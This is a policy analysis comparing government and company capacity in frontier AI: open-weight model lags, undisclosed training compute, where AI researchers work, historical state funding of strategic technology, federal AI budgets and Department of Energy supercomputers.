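More specialised tests show longer lags. In October 2026, Lee and Barry found in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Ament and Burnham found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

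Even so, half a year is a shorter delay than public developers have achieved on their own. Copying is also cheap, because models that fit on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less, as Somala and Emberson found for Epoch AI in 2025. A slightly old model can still do serious work. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each, and an intelligence agency could have run the same experiment without asking anyone for permission.

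A government with enough chips to run a large model can use one nearly as capable as the best models of six months ago. That is good enough for some work, such as translating documents or searching archives. It may not be good enough when two sides are competing to find software flaws, because the other side could be using a newer model that finds flaws the older one misses.

Copying also depends on companies continuing to publish their models' parameters. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models released in 2025. The most common release method, used for 45 of them, was an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A company can also change its policy from one model to the next. Meta published the parameters of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through an API. Chinese companies built several of the strongest open-weight models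 of early 2026, including Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an American or European government that relied on copying would depend largely on those companies.

If developers stopped publishing model parameters, governments would keep the copies they had, but those copies would fall further behind each month. A state that downloads a model controls that model but gets very little help in training the next one, which takes more than the parameters. Developers released only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 with open-source training code, and 80 without any training code.

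### What developers no longer disclose

Calculating a model's training compute by formula requires its parameter count and token count, and the leading companies have largely stopped publishing either. They often disclose the least about their most capable models. Stanford HAI finds no published parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the most expensive recent models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much major AI companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in a year.

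Estimates of company compute have become much less precise as a result. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had to rely on Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, it reasoned from the likely size of related models. Its May 2026 data contain no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

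This may explain why Grok 4, from July 2025, was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI more than a year later. If frontier training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run of July 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 400 times as much as Apertus 70B, but nobody outside the companies can say whether such a run took place.

Undisclosed models also distort benchmark comparisons. If a company keeps its best model to itself, published scores understate both what companies hold and how far open models lag behind. The sector count is more reliable, because dozens of undocumented public-sector models would have to exist to overturn a result of 87 to 1.

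Public projects publish far more about how they train their models than companies do. The Apertus team released its code, its data scripts and copies of the model from different stages of training, so the estimate of its training compute is accurate to within a few per cent. Most of the error in the compute ratio comes from the company estimate. An undisclosed company run larger than Grok 4 would widen the gap, and only an undisclosed government model could narrow it.

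## Where leading AI researchers work

A government that copies an open-weight model doesn't get the people who know how to train the next one. Most of the people who build leading models work for companies, and universities employ many of the other prominent researchers. Government agencies attract very few researchers. About 2% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada joined them in 2024. But the size of the companies' lead depends heavily on who counts as a leading researcher, and under some definitions companies have no lead.

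### Who counts as elite

Governments publish slightly more AI research than companies. Stanford HAI attributes 12.4% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to government institutions and 11.5% to companies, excluding papers whose authors' employers are unknown. Universities produced 68%. In China, the government share was 25%, compared with 18% for companies. But few of that year's roughly 258,000 publications can have had much to do with training frontier models. Studies of talent therefore tend to look only at researchers who get papers into a selective conference, whose papers attract many citations, or who wrote the papers that describe leading models.

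The best-known study is MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, counts researchers as "top-tier" if they had a paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, about a quarter of those submitted. According to the *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo drew a random sample of 186 papers and traced the careers of their 867 authors through LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. It also traced all 955 researchers who wrote the 190 papers chosen for oral presentation, and called them the "most elite".

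MacroPolo describes these groups as roughly the top 20% and top 2% of AI researchers, but the percentages are acceptance rates for papers. An excellent engineer who submits no papers is in neither group. The threshold for the top 2% group also changed between editions, since NeurIPS gave oral slots to only 0.5% of submissions in 2019. A bigger problem for comparing companies with governments is that MacroPolo recorded each author's institution as either private sector or academia, so its data cannot show how many worked for a government.

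Counts of conference authors also favour universities, where careers depend on publishing. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS 2025. Google came second, followed by Peking University and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. OpenAI, which released more notable models that year than any other organisation, was not in the top four.

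Companies look weaker still when measured by citations. By Stanford HAI's count, companies working alone wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024. This probably overstates their decline, because the count puts papers written jointly with universities in a separate category. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, while Microsoft and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, contributed to five each. MacroPolo decided against using citations partly because survey articles collect them easily and some authors agree to cite each other.

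### The people who built DeepSeek's models

Being named as an author on a frontier model's technical paper is the most direct evidence that someone helped build the model. The Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford, studied the 356 people who wrote seven papers for DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind V4 Pro. It had career affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one people had worked on all seven papers.

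A citation ranking could easily have missed many of these authors. The first edition of the study, in April 2025, covered 223 authors with a median of 249 citations. A year later the median was 681, partly because other researchers had quickly taken up DeepSeek's 2025 work. The two groups differ, since the second edition covers two more papers and applies a stricter rule for inclusion. Still, citations seem to have lagged the team's success by about a year, which makes them a poor way to spot a new team.

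Affiliation data can also put company researchers in the wrong sector. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston used software to reconstruct each DeepSeek author's full institutional history. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the 2025 edition, 171 of the 201 researchers with reliable histories were currently affiliated with a Chinese university or related research institution. Yet all of them had written papers for DeepSeek, a private company. Some may have been students or visiting academics, and others may have joined DeepSeek too recently for the database to show it. Either way, a count by listed affiliation would credit universities with much of a frontier company's work.

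### Where new PhDs go

First jobs are a narrower measure, but the data go back further and include government as a separate category. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson documented the move into industry in the journal *Science* in 2023, using data from the Computing Research Association, a North American body for computing departments. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* gives their main results. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020, while life-science companies hired 30% to 40% of PhDs in their field. Companies' recruitment of AI professors from American computer science departments also rose eightfold from 2006.

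Stanford HAI extends the series to 2024 using the association's annual survey. The table shows the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. The government figure is the total minus the other two sectors.

| Year | Companies | Universities | Government | Companies' share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
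| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Company hiring has barely grown since 2022, while university hiring has nearly doubled. Universities hired 66 of the 80 extra graduates, companies hired eight and government hired six. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from academia.

The survey is weaker evidence against a drain than it looks, because it records only a graduate's first job and so misses professors whom companies later recruit. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 researchers from MacroPolo's NeurIPS 2019 sample who had taken their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, with 41 in companies, 40 working as professors, and six finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral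 posts. Many had moved from universities to companies, and some of the 145 graduates who chose universities in 2024 may well do the same.

### Researchers who don't publish

Companies appear to be publishing a smaller share of the papers at the most selective AI conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with a company author had fallen from its 2018–2021 peak. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a similar decline in the share of papers at leading conferences that industry funded, from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022.

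They still publish, though. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) classified 44,832 AI papers that researchers posted online in 2025, before formal publication. Companies alone wrote 2,594 of them, and companies and universities together wrote 7,441, both more than in 2024. That is 35% of the papers with a known affiliation. Another 16,462 had no clear affiliation, but 62% of a hand-checked sample of 50 were purely academic. If that percentage held for all the unclear papers and the rest involved companies, the overall company share would be about 36%, almost the same. The classification has no category for government, so it cannot show whether state researchers are publishing more or less.

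What companies choose to publish probably matters more than how much they publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that the papers they still present at conferences may be essentially academic research, perhaps on material that no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, conference data disproportionately omits the people working on the next frontier model, and citation measures would undervalue them too. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of research on scientific progress, describes a study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that scientists produced less cited and less novel work the longer they spent in industry. Companies may make researchers less original, but the same pattern would appear if companies kept their staff's best ideas secret.

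Classified government research is even harder to see than companies' unpublished research, which may eventually show up in a product. Researchers on secret programmes can publish little or nothing, and their agencies never have to reveal what they have built. Publication data therefore understate both companies' and governments' AI work, and don't show which they understate more.

### How few specialists governments recruit

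The survey of new PhDs avoids the publication problem because it counts graduates whether or not they go on to write papers. Its figures for 2010 to 2024 add up to 2,263 new AI PhDs who went to companies and 77 who went to government, a ratio of about 29 to one. Government took less than 5% of the graduates in each of those years, according to Stanford HAI.

Governments in two countries recruited 77 graduates over fifteen years, while companies in the United States and Canada hired nearly four times as many in 2024 alone. Even if all 77 had stayed in government, they would number about a fifth of the 356 people who had signed DeepSeek's papers by April 2026.

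This compares recruits with authors, so it is only a rough guide to staff numbers. Governments also hire experienced researchers, people with master's degrees, and physicists or statisticians who learn AI on the job, whom the survey would not record as new AI PhDs. Some of DeepSeek's authors may have contributed only briefly. A count of technical staff at CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute or the American national laboratories would be better evidence of what governments have now. That count would still need careful interpretation, because CAISI's work includes evaluating companies' models, which someone can do very well without having trained a large model.

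In the follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang, none of the 87 researchers who stayed was working for a government agency, which also suggests low government recruitment. But the sample is weak evidence of how many American-born researchers the government employs, because American security clearances generally require citizenship, which many people who came from China as students would not have had.

### Could a state recruit a team quickly?

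A state would need few researchers by its own standards. DeepSeek's papers had 356 authors, including a stable core of 31, so a government could match the company's headcount by filling a few hundred posts. More than half of the authors with known careers had never held a post outside China, which suggests that a state wouldn't necessarily have to recruit from OpenAI or Google. Governments have also assembled scientific teams quickly in wartime.

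A new team can also get close to the frontier within a few years. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the company has since raised more than a billion dollars and released the Kimi models. A state could raise as much money, but a ministry may not be free to set its own salaries and priorities, as Moonshot was.

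Universities are the most obvious place for a state to recruit AI researchers. They employ nearly half of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still in the United States, and many already depend on public money. Canada addresses the pay problem through its Research Chairs programme, which adds public money to the salaries and grants of selected professors. Brookings describes the programme as a model for keeping academics out of industry. China has a particularly large pool of researchers to draw on. The research-data company Digital Science estimates that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

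Some countries have few AI researchers to recruit from. Stanford HAI counts people who have produced AI papers, datasets, models or inventions, a broad measure that it does not apply to China. In 2025 it counted about 220,500 in the United States, 34,400 in Britain, 3,400 in Saudi Arabia and 3,100 in the United Arab Emirates. Only a small fraction of each group would have worked on a frontier model. A Gulf state would probably have to recruit most of a large team from abroad, though Saudi Arabia was one of the few countries that gained more of these people than it lost that year.

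Stanford HAI reports that non-residents earned 55% of the doctorates American universities awarded in AI-software subjects in 2024. Most of them would be ineligible for classified work. An American agency would have to compete for the other graduates with companies that can pay far more than the civil-service scale allows. It could avoid the scale by hiring through a contractor, but it would still have to fund the higher pay.

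Pay may not be the hardest part of building a government research team. Brookings argues that much of the know-how in AI research comes from extensive experimentation, and that only the people who did it have that knowledge. A state that hired 300 good researchers from 50 different places would gain many individual skills, but the team would have no shared experience of running a large training job. DeepSeek's core group of researchers stayed at 31 when the Hoover Institution extended its study from five papers to seven. This fits the view that continuity matters, but one successful company is not enough evidence to tell how much.

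New recruits would also need chips to run experiments. Canada's public computing platform for academics met only about 20% of the demand for the graphics chips used in AI, according to Brookings. A researcher who left Anthropic for an American national laboratory would have far less computing power. Even the El Capitan supercomputer has only about one twenty-seventh of the computing power that Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and it is also used for other work.

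A wealthy state could probably assemble a capable research team within a year or two if it set aside its usual pay and hiring rules. Such a team could evaluate models, adapt open ones and advise ministers well before it could train a frontier model of its own. To train one quickly, the state would probably need an existing company's team and chips. Secondment would bring in experienced people sooner, and would ease the salary problem if their employer kept paying them. But the company would have to agree to lend people it needs for its own next model, and it could ask for them back.

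## Who pays for strategic technology, from the Manhattan Project to AI

A state that wanted its own frontier AI team would compete for people and chips with American companies that have far larger AI budgets. In the mid-1960s, by contrast, the US government paid for more than twice as much research and development (R&D) as all American businesses combined.

### The federal share of American research

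The federal government funded 66.8% of American R&D in 1964, its highest share on record, while business funded 30.8%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). By 2022 the federal share was 18% and the business share 75%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025). The latest estimate of the federal share, for 2024, is about 19%, or $148 billion out of $792 billion in 2017 dollars, based on the center's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026).

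The small rise in the federal share since 2022 may come from a change in what companies reported. In the survey for 2023, some companies stopped reporting spending that didn't meet the official definition of R&D. That lowered the business total, which would have raised the federal share even without new federal money.

Federal R&D fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, while business R&D grew from less than 1% to 2.54%. If federal spending had stayed at 1.86% of GDP, it would still be lower than business spending today and make up only about 40% of the total.

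About two thirds of American R&D is experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new products and processes. The government funds a larger share of the research that comes before development than of development itself. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics found that federal agencies funded 34% of basic and applied research in 2022, down from 45% in 2010, while businesses funded 50%.

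### Four programmes

People who propose a large state AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Early integrated circuits and the Human Genome Project are less familiar comparisons, but they are closer to AI because private companies had a stake in the outcome.

| Programme | Cost | Share of US GDP in peak year | Who paid | Who owned the results | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
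| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | 0.4% | US government | US government | Companies and universities under army direction |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $19.4 billion | 0.4% | US government | US government | NASA and its contractors |
| Integrated circuits, 1962–68 | About $400 million in government purchases | About 0.01% | Companies, with the government as main early customer | Companies | Companies |
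| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | About $3 billion (US share) | About 0.004% | Governments and a British charity | Nobody (public data) | Universities, institutes and national laboratories |
| Celera, 1998–2001 | About $300 million | Under 0.003% | Private investors | Celera | Celera |

The costs and GDP shares for the first two programmes come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million. Most of the money paid for factories. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made plutonium and enriched uranium, took around 80% of the spending, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, took 4%.

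NASA spent $3.0 billion of its $4.5 billion budget on Apollo in 1966, the program's peak year. NASA owned the rockets and spacecraft but paid companies to build most of them. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman built the lunar module.

The government was the only customer that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had to satisfy. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil embargo. That research cost $118 billion over 35 years, more than Apollo's $98 billion (both in 2008 dollars), but observers generally consider it less successful. The government spread the money over a longer period and several conflicting goals, and the resulting technology had to sell on a private market. Most customers for AI are private too, so a state AI programme with a large budget could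 still produce systems that few people wanted to use.

Integrated circuits show what the state can do purely as a buyer. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor invented them in 1958 and 1959 with company money. But the first chips were too expensive for ordinary electronics, and the buyers who would pay were the Minuteman missile programme and Apollo, which needed small, light computers. The economist John Tilton published these figures for American production in 1971:

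| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% |

The average price fell from $50 to $2.33 over those six years, and commercial buyers entered the market. Government purchases rose from $4 million to about $115 million, even as their share fell by nearly two thirds. The state's share can therefore shrink because other customers have started buying, even if the state has not cut its spending.

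The publicly funded Human Genome Project had a private rival. The US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy started the project in 1990, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for much of the British work. Celera, a company led by the biologist Craig Venter, entered in 1998 and promised to finish sooner with a faster method. The two sides announced drafts together in June 2000. Celera spent perhaps a tenth as much, but it used the public project's data, which the project's laboratories posted online within a day of producing it. Celera planned to sell access to its own database, but that business did not last once a free version existed. A government that downloads an open-weight AI model today saves money much as Celera did, by building on work that others chose to publish.

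### Government-owned, contractor-operated

The Manhattan Project depended on private organisations even though the state paid for everything. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Kodak's subsidiary Tennessee Eastman and a Union Carbide subsidiary ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Martinez and Byrne see this combination of science, universities, the military and industry as central to the project.

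The arrangement continued after the war under the name "government-owned, contractor-operated". The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and an agency sets the mission and budget. A company, a university or a partnership of the two manages the site under a contract, and the agency reimburses its costs and usually pays a fee. When the contract ends, the agency can hire a different manager while the laboratory and most of its staff stay in place. The staff work for the contractor, so civil-service pay scales don't apply to them. The Department of Energy still runs 16 of its 17 national laboratories this way.

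The private role is partly hidden in official statistics. When the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports who performs federally funded R&D, it groups the government's own laboratories with "federally funded research and development centers", which include contractor-operated laboratories such as Los Alamos. Together they performed $61 billion of the $142 billion in R&D that the government funded in 2023 (in 2017 dollars), and contractors' employees did part of that work. Universities performed $44 billion and businesses $27 billion, which together make up half the total.

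Governments have paid private organizations to work on strategic technology for more than eighty years. Frontier AI differs in who owns the equipment. At Hanford, a company operated a government-owned plant, whereas a ministry that uses a frontier model today usually sends its requests to a private company's machines. A government with enough money could apply the Hanford arrangement to AI by buying a cluster and paying OpenAI or Anthropic to run it.

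### What companies spend on AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to put more than $700 billion into capital spending in 2026. Capital spending pays for things that last for years, such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares the plans that the companies announced over the year:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
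| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

After the companies' first-quarter results, the total was about $725 billion, so most of the increase came in the spring. Microsoft lowered its plan in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, includes as much as $88 billion for SpaceX, which owns xAI, and reaches $828 billion for the five companies.

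RSM's *American economy is a resilient beast even as job creation slows* put the American economy at roughly $30 trillion in late 2025, which would make the four companies' plans about 2.4% or 2.5% of GDP. The economy has grown since. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reported that GDP in current dollars was growing at an annual rate of 8.3% in the third quarter of 2025, and a full year at that rate would bring the share down to about 2.2% or 2.3%. Either share is roughly six times that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo in its peak year, and higher than the 1.86% of GDP that the federal government spent on all R&D in 1964.

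The comparison overstates the companies' AI spending in the United States, because they spend part of this money abroad and part of it on things other than AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. But AI's share of GDP would fall to Apollo's level only if AI made up less than about a sixth of the four companies' spending, which is hard to believe. Alphabet said the vast majority of its third-quarter spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI.

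Some spending doesn't appear in these totals. Meta has committed 20% of the $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Outside investors are to provide the rest, and Meta will lease the buildings once they are ready.

Investors may not pay for this indefinitely. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) cites a Reuters analysis in which the same four companies and Oracle had $556.9 billion in capital spending from January to September, $14 billion more than their operations brought in. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). But the companies say they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.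 Alphabet already has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which would make a sudden stop difficult. Public funding can also fall quickly, and for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo it fell almost as fast as it had risen.

Lynch puts private investment in AI companies at $344.7 billion worldwide for 2025, including $285.9 billion in the United States, or just under 1% of US GDP. Adding this to capital spending would count some dollars twice. For example, an investor may put a billion dollars into Anthropic, which pays it to Amazon for computing, and Amazon may then spend it on chips. The label "private" is also imprecise, since Gulf sovereign funds have bought shares in several AI developers and Chinese government guidance funds support companies in ways that private totals can miss.

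### Federal AI budgets

The main official count of federal AI research comes from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing and networks. NITRD separates "core AI", meaning research mainly about AI, from "AI crosscut", meaning the AI part of research that is mainly about something else, such as robotics. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the following figures for core AI, in millions of dollars:

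| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 550 | 549 | 412 |
| Department of War, excluding DARPA | 359 | 430 | 340 |
| Department of Energy, excluding its nuclear weapons agency | 292 | 401 | 313 |
| DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| National Institutes of Health | 290 | 289 | 172 |
| All others | 423 | 364 | 355 |
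| Total | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |

The 2026 request was $2.8 billion, including the crosscut money. The National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research arm take part in the programme, but the published tables list neither, so any AI research they fund from secret budgets is missing.

Congress often rejects cuts proposed in budget requests. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the administration asked for $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2027, $4.8 billion less than Congress had given it for 2026. The foundation funds more core AI research than any other agency on the list, so actual federal spending in 2026 may well exceed the request. The 2027 proposal would raise some smaller budgets, including that of CAISI, the centre that evaluates frontier models, which would get $27 million.

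The 2025 estimate for government spending on core AI is $2.36 billion, about 0.008% of GDP. The four companies spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. The companies' daily figure is close to the government's annual one, but it measures capital projects rather than spending on core AI.

### Comparing like with like

Public comparisons often match a company's spending in one category with a government's spending in another. Research spending funds work to find things out, and capital spending buys equipment and buildings. Procurement is government spending on finished goods and services, such as an agency's subscription to an AI model. A subsidy is government support for someone else's project through a grant, a cheap loan or a tax break.

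*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares $3.3 billion of non-defence federal AI research with more than $109 billion of private AI investment. It argues that federal research has fallen short of an official commission's goal of $32 billion a year by 2026, which the federal figure alone is enough to show. But private investment also pays for marketing, customer service and computing bills, so the 33-to-1 ratio doesn't compare research spending alone.

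The size of the gap depends greatly on the categories:

| Comparison | Companies | US government | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending against core AI research, 2026 | $720–740 billion | $1.8 billion (request) | About 400 to 1 |
| Private AI investment (2024) against non-defence AI research (2025) | $109 billion | $3.3 billion | 33 to 1 |
| Capital spending against computing infrastructure, 2026 | $720–740 billion | $1.4 billion (request) | About 510 to 1 |
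| Capital spending against computing infrastructure, 2024 | About $250 billion | $1.9 billion | About 130 to 1 |
| All R&D, 2024 (2017 dollars) | $592 billion | $148 billion | 4 to 1 |
| Basic and applied research, 2022 | 50% of the total | 34% of the total | 1.5 to 1 |

Comparing matching categories nearly closes the gap for research in general but widens it for computing. The closest match to company data centres in the federal tables is the figure for computing infrastructure, which covers large research machines and their software. The match is imperfect because the figure includes running costs and much of it has little to do with AI. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports a proposal for a larger purchase, $1.2 billion of AI supercomputers in 2027. Both sides here are capital spending, and the four companies would spend that amount in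 less than a day at their 2026 rate.

The table does not compare company and government spending on AI research, the comparison that matters most, because companies rarely disclose how much of their R&D concerns AI. American businesses funded roughly $740 billion of R&D in 2024, in that year's prices. If a tenth of that was AI research, companies outspent the government's core AI programmes by about 33 to 1. If a twentieth was, the ratio was about 17 to 1. Either gap is large, but a determined government could close it far more easily than a gap of 500 to 1.

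Procurement is harder to put an upper limit on, because agencies buy AI as part of larger contracts for software, cloud services and weapons. The Congressional Research Service put the Pentagon's entire R&D request for 2026 at $112.9 billion, of which $37.1 billion depended on a supplementary bill. Even if all of it had gone to AI, the four companies' capital spending would have been more than six times as large.

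The US government indirectly funds a small part of company spending through subsidies and tax breaks. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for American chip factories, and since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $1 billion of servers can get up to $210 million of tax relief at once instead of over several years. The benefit is mostly in the timing, since the government collects more tax in later years, and it does not appear in any AI budget.

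The Manhattan Project's costs can also be split between infrastructure and research. The plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge correspond to today's data centres, and Los Alamos to a research laboratory. If Los Alamos received its usual 4% of the project's spending in the peak year, it cost about 0.016% of GDP, only twice the share that federal core AI research receives now. Federal research spending as a share of GDP is therefore not so far below the wartime level, but the government has not built the equivalent of Hanford.

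### Private money before AI

Private money led strategic technology long before AI, although some commentators describe AI as the first case. Britain's railway boom was privately funded and larger, relative to the economy, than today's spending on data centres. In 1847 railway companies invested roughly 7% of Britain's national income, nearly all of it from private shareholders, and armies soon came to depend on railways.

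Aviation also began privately. The Wright brothers paid for their experiments with profits from their bicycle business, while the US War Department gave $50,000 to a rival, Samuel Langley, whose aircraft fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903. The army bought its first Wright aeroplane in 1909. But military orders, rather than private customers, first made aviation a large industry. American factories built about 400 aircraft in 1916, about 14,000 in 1918 (almost all for the military) and about 300 in 1920.

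Radio is a closer precedent for AI because it grew through private demand. Guglielmo Marconi founded his company in 1897 with investors' money and sold equipment to both shipping lines and navies. In the 1920s, households bought enough radio sets to make broadcasting a mass industry. Integrated circuits fall between the two cases, since companies paid for the invention and the government bought nearly all the early output.

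The atomic bomb, the space rocket and the early computer chip all depended on government money or orders while they were at the leading edge. Frontier AI has depended on government support much less, but only in the expensive stage of building large models. Governments helped fund the science behind those models. DARPA began funding AI research in the 1960s, and Canadian public grants supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks when few companies were interested.

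The US government also took over a radio network that had been built mostly with private money. When the country entered the First World War in April 1917, the navy seized the private radio stations, and it kept them until 1920. In 1919, the navy encouraged General Electric to buy Marconi's American subsidiary and form the Radio Corporation of America, because naval officers did not want a British company to control the country's long-distance communications.

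## The US Department of Energy and its national laboratories

The Department of Energy inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and owns the US government's fastest publicly known computers. It bought the computers mainly for simulation. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and its weapons laboratories have since relied on computer models to check that ageing warheads would still work. Other laboratories wanted similar machines to model the climate, new materials and fusion reactors. Few companies needed a single computer that large, so the department was often the first customer for a new generation of supercomputers.

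These computers became suitable for AI partly by accident. By about 2010, electricity use was limiting how much faster Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee could make a machine with ordinary processors. The laboratory turned to graphics chips (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and use less power for each. Training a neural network consists mostly of the same kind of arithmetic. Oak Ridge's Titan, in 2012, was the first supercomputer to use GPUs at scale, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. Its successors, Summit and Frontier, also used GPUs, and each of the three was the world's fastest computer for a time. The department therefore already had thousands of GPUs when AI developers began to need that many.

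Companies have since bought far more chips, chosen for speed on 8-bit numbers. The department still needs speed on 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over the millions of steps in a simulation. When El Capitan entered the Top500 ranking in first place, the analyst Addison Snell said in insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024) that high-precision computing was still paramount for the department's science. In November 2026, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora ranked second, third and fourth, behind a Chinese machine called LineShine. Only 27 new systems joined the list, the fewest since it began in 1993. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* attributes this to AI data centres taking most of the new hardware.

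### The machines in H100e

H100e can be calculated from chip specifications, but not directly from Top500 results. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips. AMD rates each at 1,961 trillion 8-bit operations a second, almost the same as the H100's 1,979 trillion. Frontier's older AMD chips are no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit, so 16-bit speed is the fairer comparison. Each is rated at 383 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against the H100's 989 trillion. Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026, has a published 8-bit peak of 20 exaflops, or 20 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives about 10,100 H100e.

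Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is harder to convert to H100 equivalents. At Intel's rating of 1,678 trillion 8-bit operations a second per chip, it would equal about 54,000 H100s. But HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives Aurora's 64-bit peak as 1.98 exaflops, or about 31 trillion operations a second per chip, compared with 52 trillion in Intel's specification. The chips at Argonne apparently run at about 60% of their rated speed, which lowers the total to roughly 32,000 H100s.

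| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Peak 64-bit speed (exaflops) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 44,500 | 2.75 | 44,000 |
| Aurora | Argonne | 64,000 | 1.98 | 32,000 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 38,000 | 2.06 | 14,600 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 4,000 | 0.32 | 10,100 |
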